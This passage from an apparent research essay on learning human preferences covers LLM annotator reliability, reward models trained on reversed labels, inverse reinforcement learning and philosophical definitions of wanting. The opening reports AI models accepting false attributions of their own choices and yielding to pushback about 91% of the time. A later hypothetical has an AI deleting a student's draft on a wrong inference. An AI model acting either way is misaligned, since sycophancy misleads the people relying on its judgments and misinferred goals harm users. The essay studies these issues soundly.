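Using language models as annotators may not fully avoid these problems. Wu had 15 models choose between the answers in 200 pairs, then told each model that it had made the opposite choice, with a remark such as "Great, so you preferred Response A". Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

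In those tests, the model's earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a choice, without reasons, four accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate went from 1.5% to 51.7%, the largest increase Wu reports. Six models still corrected the false attribution almost every time.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter said that the other answer was much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. These models had just shown that they could look up their own choice, so the result reflects sycophancy rather than memory. The result matters less when a model judges each pair once and nobody replies. The models Wu tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also well behind the best models available in late 2026.

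### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiment tested what happens to a reward model when many of its labels are wrong. It used Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and reversed a random share of them before training two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 2 billion.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of the result. Suppose people choose A over B with probability q, and someone reverses a share s of the labels. The data then show A winning with probability

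$$q' = q(1-s) + (1-q)s$$

If q is above one half and fewer than half the labels are wrong, q′ is also above one half. A therefore keeps the higher score, but its lead shrinks. The middle column below shows the lead in Bradley–Terry scores when q = 0.9, and the last column shows what Wu measured for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Predicted lead of A over B | Measured fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
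| 0% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people chose. As the share of wrong labels grows, accuracy hardly changes at first because it depends only on which score is higher. The reward margin, which is the chosen answer's average lead in score, halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the drop in margin.

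Wu found that the reward models also got worse at selecting answers. A smaller margin doesn't always cause this, since a model that still ranks answers correctly can pick the best one. Each model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 64 new ones, and a reward model trained on the original labels judged the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With half the labels reversed, they didn't improve on it at all, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

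Errors also do more damage when the margin between two answers is small. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is a concern because people are most likely to construct their preferences when two answers are hard to tell apart.

The experiment doesn't establish how many real labels are wrong. The 91% isn't an error rate for RLHF, because Wu swapped participants' choices after they had made them, and nobody secretly does that in ordinary annotation. Together, the two experiments show that unreliable labels could do damage without lowering accuracy much, but someone still has to measure how unreliable real labels are.

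### Practice, feedback and arbitrary anchors

Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to remove preference reversals, later proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. He set out this "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, a student who has never priced a bet gives a confused first answer. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, her answers settle on what she wants.

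Some evidence supports him. Collins and James (2015) report that Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, made reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals go equally often in both directions, as random errors would.

But a person whose prices come to agree with her choices may have discovered a preference, or she may have learned that the two ought to match and adjusted one of them. The students who changed their answers after a little persuasion became more consistent, but nobody could say whether their new answers were closer to what they had wanted all along.

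In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report six experiments in which an arbitrary number, or anchor, strongly influenced the first value people put on familiar products and simple experiences. The anchor sometimes came from the person's own social security number. Yet people's later answers were orderly, with higher values for noticeably better or larger things.

Suppose one person sees a low number and then prices an ordinary bottle of wine at $10 and a good one at $15. Another sees a high number and says $30 and $45. Both price the good wine 50% higher, and each could pass the kind of consistency test economists apply to purchases, even though an unrelated number influenced the level of every price. They may really prefer the good wine, even if their prices don't reflect how much they value either bottle.

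*Coherent Arbitrariness* also reports that experience with a product didn't reduce the effect, and that market forces don't necessarily reduce it either. This conflicts with Plott's hypothesis that practice uncovers stable values. If it does, people who start from randomly assigned high and low anchors should end up naming the same price on average. The gap should remain if practice only makes them consistent with their first answer.

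Attempts to replicate the anchoring results have had mixed success. Some found much smaller effects on prices, and others found none distinguishable from chance, so we can't assume that an irrelevant number usually moves a price as far as it did in the original experiments. But consistent answers would still be weak evidence of a preexisting preference, because even a small anchoring effect can shift a whole series of prices without making them inconsistent.

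Both sides may be right about different things. Plott's conditions are easiest to meet for something like coffee, because people buy it often and soon learn whether they enjoy it. They are harder to meet for unfamiliar experiences. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec present three studies in which some people didn't know whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it.

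Annotators are usually closer to the second case. They judge an answer to someone else's question and never find out whether the advice worked. A company could give them practice and feedback, but it would have to decide which answers to call correct. The annotators might then become more consistent by learning the company's preferences, much like the participants whom researchers trained to fit a response model.

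## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

People's behaviour can be misleading about what they want, even when they know what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still hands it in late. Most people would say that she wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. Anyone who took her actions at face value would conclude that she likes losing sleep over deadlines she then misses. Her actions fit both explanations, so ruling out the second requires something other than her actions.

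### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In outline:

1. Record what the person does in each situation. This is her policy.
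2. Assume a response model, which says what policy a person with a given reward function would follow.
3. Find the reward functions that would produce the observed policy under that model.

This method accounts for where each action leads, unlike the consistency tests that economists apply to purchases. A step that looks pointless may bring the person closer to something she wants.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the method. An engineer who wants a car to imitate a skilled driver needs only a reward function that produces good driving, whether or not the driver shares it. Learning what the driver values requires the driver's own reward function, which is much harder to get.

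### What stays ambiguous when people plan perfectly

Suppose the response model is right and the person always takes the best available action. A commuter walks the shortest route to her office, which passes a bakery. She may like walking past the bakery, or it may just be on the way.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that experiments can settle this kind of question. If roadworks make another route equally short and she still always walks past the bakery, the bakery is probably worth something to her. In the paper's maze example, an agent chooses a lesser square over its favourite when the favourite is at least 11 steps away and the lesser one is at most 4. That choice also shows how the two rewards compare in size.

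Other ambiguities remain however many experiments we run. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one route to another. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the commuter's behaviour. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change it either if the task has no end point, but it can in a task that ends, such as the robot's walk to its goal. Amin and Singh consider these ambiguities harmless. Rescaled rewards are the same incentives in different units, and the zero function matters only if we seriously think the commuter has no goals.

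If researchers could design any environment, a small number of experiments would reveal all the other differences between rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure finds the best and worst places by making the agent choose between pairs. It then compares each remaining place with a gamble between the best and the worst, as in the standard gamble. Real researchers have less control. In a simulation where the researchers could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze whose best square was worth 10 points, the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

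Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions are consistent with each kind of data. Two kinds of change to the rewards don't affect the policy of a person who follows the Boltzmann choice rule.

Potential shaping gives a person a bonus for reaching a place and takes it back when she leaves. Suppose the person has a discount factor of 0.9, so a point one step from now is worth 0.9 points to her today. A 9-point bonus for entering a café and a 10-point penalty for leaving it on the next step then cancel out, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

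The other change moves reward between the possible results of one action. If a picnic has an even chance of sun or rain, rewards of 10 for sun and 0 for rain average 5. So do rewards of 0 and 10, or of 1,000 and −990. Someone who cares only about the average behaves the same way in all three cases.

Neither ambiguity matters if we only want to plan for the same person in the same circumstances, since all these reward functions lead to the same plan. But if the picnic moves to a city where the sun shines 90% of the time, the three pairs average 9, 1 and 801. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities in a new environment differ from the old ones, the learned rewards can average to any value. Their proof assumes that a reward can depend on how an action turns out.

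Watching the person in several environments also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that when people choose with a certain kind of random noise, their policy leaves one unknown for each place. For example, with 10 places and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the policy gives only 20 independent numbers because the three probabilities in each place must add up to one. They prove that observing behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine these unknowns up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a later proof that suitably varied environments let a learned reward function carry over to new ones even if some ambiguity remains.

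All of these results take the response model as given.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the response model is unknown as well. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what she wants into what she does, and it includes all her skill, false beliefs and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy π:

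$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees the policy π but neither the planner p nor the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. A planner that returns π for every reward function is enough to prove this.

Suppose Ben's alarm rings at 7:00. He presses snooze, gets up at 7:30 and misses breakfast. Most people would say that he wants breakfast but can't resist the warm bed. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit a person's behaviour equally well. For Ben they look like this:

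| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always does what Ben does | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and would press snooze whatever he wanted |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, moment by moment |
| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ben does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |

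The third pair reverses both parts of the second, and the two reversals cancel out. Reversing both parts of the sensible explanation has the same result. Perhaps Ben wants to miss breakfast and stay out of bed, but his planner turns every goal into its opposite before acting on it.

Watching Ben in more environments can't separate these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Ben would do in every situation, and each explanation predicts all of it correctly. Amin and Singh can use additional environments to learn more about what an agent wants because they assume that the agent plans perfectly.

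The explanations do have different implications for how to help Ben. An assistant that accepted the greedy pair would let him sleep, and one that accepted the reversed pair would get him up at 7:00. One that accepted the first pair would have no reason to do either.

The assistant also has no safe strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Suppose sleeping in and getting up could each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ben. If the assistant always wakes him, its regret could be 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other strategy does better.

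### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

The pairs in the table look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument goes as follows:

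1. Any pair that fits Ben also provides a way to compute his policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "return 1 if this is what Ben does and 0 otherwise".
3. All three degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
4. Reversing the planner and the reward function in the sensible explanation adds only a few lines, so the reversed version is about as simple as the original.

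What counts as "close" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0" and every rival takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign take short programs, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be very large.

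If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, even ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. A preference for simplicity might then strongly favour the explanation that Ben wants breakfast over the explanation that he wants to miss it, or the reverse, depending on the language used to describe them. That would give a definite answer, but for a reason that has nothing to do with Ben.

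Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and reversing an explanation hardly changes its complexity. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give several reasons. The sensible explanation would have to specify the size of every bias and account for details such as why arbitrary numbers seemed to shift people's prices more for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. In 1974, the people Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais paradox disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for extracting goals from behaviour.

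The conjecture is plausible, but no one can prove it without a formal definition of "sensible". Even if it is false, simplicity wouldn't single out the sensible explanation, because that explanation is only about as simple as the three pairs in the table and its reversed version.

Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, at least if the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But a mixture of them could still satisfy that requirement, for example by using the greedy planner at weekends and the planner that ignores rewards the rest of the week.

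### Normative assumptions

To choose between the explanations, the observer needs a premise about what counts as a want or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observation alone can't supply it. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are tells us how they ought to be. Several assumptions would favour the sensible explanation of Ben:

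- People usually do things that serve their goals reasonably well.
- A choice that someone regrets every time is a mistake.
- A plan made calmly the night before says more about what a person wants than an impulse at 7:00.

Each of these could be wrong about what Ben wants. Last night's plan may reflect what he thinks a disciplined person would do, and his regret at 9:00 may only mean that he is hungry.

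People judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, since their theorem applies to human observers too. People who share assumptions can agree even if those assumptions are false, and not everyone shares them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

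Looking inside a person's head would not be enough to solve the problem. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has an even better hand. If we could read the program she was following, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But variables in a brain have no labels, so we would still need to work out which one represented her chance of winning.

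### Noisy rationality and known biases

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses the Boltzmann choice rule or something close to it. Its normative assumption is that people make mistakes at random and choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the reversed planner, but it also leads the method to interpret every persistent habit as a preference.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If she smokes on 90% of the occasions when she could, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 puts smoking 2.2 units of utility above not smoking. Watching her for longer makes this estimate more precise, but it still leaves out her wish to quit.

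Evans and colleagues instead build particular biases into the response model. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Under this rule, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. She therefore plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes her mind on the thirtieth day.

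Evans and colleagues applied their model to a simulated person who walks through a small town, stopping twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A standard model infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model can explain the doughnut stops as temptation, but it gives only a 59% probability that she prefers the café. That probability rises if the researchers assume from the start that very random behaviour is less likely.

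They also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, after first showing them two walks that suggested a preference for the café. People rated temptation the most plausible explanation. This is good evidence that people find such explanations natural, as one would expect if they share a normative assumption. But it can't show that the walker's long-term preference is the real one, just as session lengths couldn't show which of a social media user's two selves to believe.

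Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues point out that hyperbolic discounting could also explain the student's late paper, if she enjoyed long nights of writing. An AI system that inferred this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

When the bias is known, biased behaviour can reveal more about what a person wants than perfect planning does. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever she wants, but an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward, so her path shows where that reward is.

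These models usually assume that a bias stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on learning rewards from imperfect people assumed a fixed policy, and it studies people who are still learning. The student may estimate her next paper better, and a model that assumes a constant error would then wrongly attribute her improvement to a change in what she wants.

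### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. If we know that the student wanted to finish ten earlier papers on time, we can measure how badly she underestimates the work and correct for it on the eleventh. Shah and colleagues tested this idea on 12 types of simulated people in mazes, including perfect, short-sighted and overconfident planners. Half of the types also made random errors.

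In one version, a neural network used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how each type planned. The researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 new examples. In another version, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then training adjusted both the network and the inferred rewards to fit the observed behaviour. The table shows how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

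| How the planner was obtained | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned without known rewards or that starting point | 3% |

Learning the planner helped, but the last row shows that the inferred rewards were nearly worthless without the assumption that people plan almost perfectly. The theorem gives reason to expect this, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish a good planner with sensible goals from a bad planner with the opposite goals.

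The networks were also imprecise. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, they recovered 98% of the reward for a perfect planner, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact algorithm also recovered 96–99% for four of the five types of biased planner without random errors, but only 9% for a Boltzmann planner, which makes random errors. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, and better ones could be more precise, but they would need the same assumptions.

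One assumption is that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, but the student may underestimate how long papers take and overestimate how long train journeys take. The other is that somebody knows the goals in the training tasks. In a simulation, the researchers knew the goals because they wrote the rewards themselves. With real people, they might use chess games and assume that the players want to win, but a parent playing a small child may not want to, just as Alice may not want to win at poker.

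### Combining several kinds of feedback

An observer can also ask Ben what he wants, or let him correct an assistant that wakes him. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity whenever each source rules out some reward functions that the other does not. They add that within a single environment, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities, so data from several environments may help more than several kinds of data from one.

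Their proof assumes that the response model for each source is correct, and every new kind of feedback needs its own model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, using the scheme that Jeon and colleagues proposed. In that scheme, punishing a robot counts as preferring what the person had expected it to do. That seems reasonable when the person is training the robot, but less so when they punish it only because they are annoyed.

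If Ben presses snooze every morning but says every evening that he wants breakfast, his actions and words conflict. An observer who believes what Ben says assumes that people are more reliable when they talk about their goals than when they act on them. The theorem also covers speech, since what Ben says is part of his policy. A planner that ignores rewards could produce a policy that includes saying "I want breakfast" every evening.

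### How much damage a slightly wrong model does

No response model will describe people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. They consider 0.5 a very large error.

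Skalse and Abate first prove that if actual behaviour differs even slightly from a response model's predictions, no model in a broad class that includes the Boltzmann rule can guarantee that the error stays below any given level short of 1. Someone with a very slight preference for tea might choose it over coffee 50.1% of the time. If a habit of reaching to the left lowers that to 49.9%, the Boltzmann rule implies that she prefers coffee. On their scale, this is a complete reversal, although she would be almost as happy with coffee. The scale ignores how strong her preferences are overall, so the result sounds more alarming than it is in cases like this.

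Their results on planning are more worrying. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the error can be 0.5 or more. In the café example, a bonus of 9,000 points for entering and a penalty of 10,000 for leaving on the next step cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can't tell whether they are part of the person's reward function. But if her discount factor is really 0.91, the penalty is worth 9,100 points when she enters, and each visit loses her 100 points. Larger bonuses and penalties would make this loss as large as we like. This matters in practice because researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

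The same goes for a small error about how the world works. If the chance of sun is 51% instead of 50%, picnic rewards of 10 and 0 average 5.1, while rewards of 1,000 and −990 average 24.9. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that most response models should have both weaknesses. A wrong value of β, by contrast, does no harm once the full policy is known, because it only rescales the rewards.

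These are worst cases, and they don't show how large the error usually is. One remedy is to exclude extreme reward functions, on the grounds that nobody values entering a café at 9,000 points. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions might help, as long as they don't exclude the person's true reward function. But deciding which wants are too strange to consider requires another normative assumption.

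Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that small, deliberately chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the response model, so improving the model is worth the effort. Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice, and that many of its results depend on a technical condition nobody has shown to hold in typical cases.

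An observer can't be certain what people believe, either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an agent's actions generally reveal only part of what it believes about the world. To explain the student's late paper, an observer has to infer how long she thought it would take as well as how much she cared about the deadline.

A wrong response model can also fit the data well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-entropy model, a common version of noisy rationality, can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero chance. If a person doesn't choose the way the model assumes, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be hers. For example, the model could match everything the student does and still assign a reward to missing deadlines.

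## What each formal definition counts as wanting

Nora watches short videos for three hours most nights. When the app asks, she rates them as middling. She says she would rather read, and on the nights she does, she enjoys it more. When she has time to think it over, she wants some of both.

A researcher could record all of these facts without error or contradiction, but would still need a definition of wanting to say what Nora wants. The main definitions lead to different answers in her case.

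| Nora wants an option more if | Verdict |
|---|---|
| she chooses it, or would choose it | Videos |
| she ranks it higher, all things considered | Reading |
| she enjoys it more while it lasts | Mostly reading |
| she would want it if she were informed and reflective | Some of both |
| she never chooses the other when she could have it | No verdict |

Picking one of these definitions means making a normative assumption, because it decides in advance which facts about Nora count.

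### Choice and judgment

If a preference is a disposition to choose, Nora prefers videos. The neo-Samuelsonian economists who use this definition don't claim that the videos are good for her, so Sen's criticism doesn't count against their view. The definition works well for predicting what she'll do at nine tomorrow evening.

Actual choices cover only some of people's preferences. People can prefer one lottery prize to another, for example, but they don't get to choose which one the lottery pays out. A defender can extend the definition to include the prize Nora would pick if she could. But her pick would depend on what she would believe about that imaginary situation and how she would weigh it up, so this version of the definition is harder to separate from a claim about her mind.

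The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks statements about preferences are claims about the mind. In his definition, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks affects their value, including her moral commitments. He calls this ranking a total subjective comparative evaluation. It may still be hasty or badly informed.

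Hausman can explain why preferences should be transitive. If x is more valuable than y, all things considered, and y is more valuable than z, then x must be more valuable than z. He doesn't think that reasoning always produces a complete ranking, though.

If "I'd rather read" is an honest report, Nora ranks reading above videos. Yet she watches videos in the evening. Her words and behaviour don't show whether she ranks videos higher at nine o'clock and changes her mind by morning, or acts against a ranking that never changes.

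Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference, and that Hausman has instead given them a useful model of their theory. This is a fair reply for an economist who predicts sales, because the predictions can succeed whatever a preference is. It is less helpful to someone designing a better evening for Nora, who has to decide whether to go by her words or her behaviour.

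### Enjoyment, wanting and liking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished the utility that explains people's decisions from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. With Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, he set out conditions under which the value of an experience is the sum of its moments:

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Here u(t) is how good the person feels at time t, and T is how long the experience lasts. Suppose Nora's enjoyment, averaged over each hour, looks like this:

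| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Videos | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Three hours of reading add up to 19, three hours of videos to 15, and two hours of reading plus one of videos to 21. Her best evening therefore mixes the two, even though she enjoys reading more on average. These sums are meaningful only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of enjoyment, which researchers also assume when they average satisfaction ratings.

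People's choices can conflict with this sum. In 1993, Kahneman and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial, and in another for the same 60 seconds plus 30 more while the water warmed slightly. When choosing which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one. If experienced utility is the standard, they chose wrongly, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. They seem to have judged the trials by how they remembered them, and the milder ending left a better memory.

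Work by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson suggests another reason people might choose what they don't enjoy most. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, so researchers can judge how much a rat likes a food by watching its face. When Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in certain parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food but still licked their lips as usual when someone put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, raising dopamine made rats work harder for sugar but didn't make them show more signs of liking it.

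Wanting and liking therefore seem to depend on partly separate processes in the brain. If so, Nora could feel strongly drawn to her phone while getting only moderate pleasure from it, even if she judges correctly how pleasant the videos are. But she may instead choose her phone because she is too tired to read, or just because it is closer than her book. The experiments also rely on a response model, because researchers have to assume that a rat's face shows what it likes. Even if the two processes are entirely separate, that doesn't establish which of them should count as Nora's preference.

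A common objection to the enjoyment definition is that people want things other than pleasant feelings. Nora might work through a difficult history book because she wants to understand the period, and be glad she did, without enjoying any of it. Kahneman's own position allowed for this, since he presented momentary experience as an important part of well-being but not the whole of it.

Measuring enjoyment is also difficult. The economist Bernheim argues that attempts to measure well-being directly face serious conceptual difficulties. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgments of their own happiness, like their choices, depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Replacing choices with happiness ratings may therefore still produce inconsistent answers.

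### What an informed person would want

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 that a person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. Write Nora* for Nora under those conditions. Then

$$x \succ_{\text{Nora}} y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{Nora* prefers } x \text{ to } y$$

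In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton suggested a variation in which what is good for a person is what her informed self would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

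This variation avoids some odd results. A Nora who already knew the contents of every book might see no point in reading, but she could still want the actual Nora to read.

Nora's Sunday reflection is some evidence of what Nora* would want, but the two can differ because Nora may not know how late-night videos affect her sleep or how long she spends on them. With that information, she might want a different mixture, or no videos at all.

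The philosopher Connie Rosati questions whether full information is possible. To know exactly what several different lives are like, Nora might have to go through experiences that would change her. She could become so unlike her present self that it's hard to see why her new wishes should decide what she wants now. A defender can instead correct only particular mistakes, such as Nora's belief that she watches for one hour when she really watches for three. But the defender must then decide which mistakes to correct, and whether being in the mood for videos is one of them.

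### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, kept choice as the guide to welfare but allowed for people whose choices conflict. They describe a decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options. The letter d stands for an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner who wants to help should ignore, such as the order of the options in a list. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. Then x ranks above y if

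$$y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ where both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available}$$

In words, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when she could have x.

This ranking can't be circular. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A. Whichever option someone chose from all three, she would be passing up one that supposedly ranks above it. The argument assumes that we know what she would choose from all three. If the stamp collector with circular preferences takes A when she sees all three stamps, A ranks above B and B ranks above C. The ranking doesn't order A and C, because she takes C when only those two are on offer.

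Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, of all the rules that never overrule a choice, this one settles the most comparisons, though it still leaves many open. Suppose Nora's phone has a lock. When she decides at breakfast how to spend the evening, she locks the phone and later reads. When she decides at nine in the evening, she watches videos. Because she has chosen each option over the other, the rule doesn't rank them, and it still wouldn't if she had used the lock only once in a thousand evenings.

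The same thing happens with prices. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. If one person gave both answers, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but it would not rank the mug against $5.

Conflicts over time can make the rule almost useless for long-term decisions. Suppose that Nora counts anything later than today at 95% of its value, and otherwise treats all days alike. If two rewards arrive tomorrow, the rule ranks the larger one higher. If both arrive in 30 days, it ranks the larger one higher only when

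$$0.95^{30} \times \text{larger} > 0.95 \times \text{smaller}$$

which means the larger reward must be worth more than about 4.4 times as much to her. This seems absurd, since both rewards arrive on the same day. It happens because the rule considers every possible way of arranging the decision, including long sequences of daily choices. Over 30 days, someone could arrange the choices so that her daily impatience led her step by step to the smaller reward. One such sequence is enough to prevent a verdict.

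We could try to remove Nora's conflict by including the time of choice in each option's description, so that "videos chosen at nine" and "videos chosen at breakfast" are different options. Bernheim and Rangel object that her choices would then no longer guide anyone acting on her behalf, who can give her videos but not videos she chose herself at nine. This objection doesn't apply to a car's colour, because a red car is still red when somebody else chooses it.

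Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. Their clearest case is an American visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a car. Stepping into the road isn't evidence that the visitor wanted to be hit. In less obvious cases, they would accept evidence from psychology or neuroscience that a person had misunderstood her options.

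Nora's evening choices are harder to discard on these grounds, because she knows what the videos and the book are like. Some people would still discard them as lapses of self-control, while others would discard her morning choices, because people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle this. Asking Nora which choices should count wouldn't settle it either, because she would have to answer at some particular time. If she answered at breakfast, we'd have to decide whether breakfast is the right time to ask.

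### The rational self inside the person

Many behavioural economists go further than discarding a few choices. When a person's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant, these economists treat this as a mistake and try to work out what the person would have chosen without it. Infante and colleagues follow Hausman in calling this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, use as their standard what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

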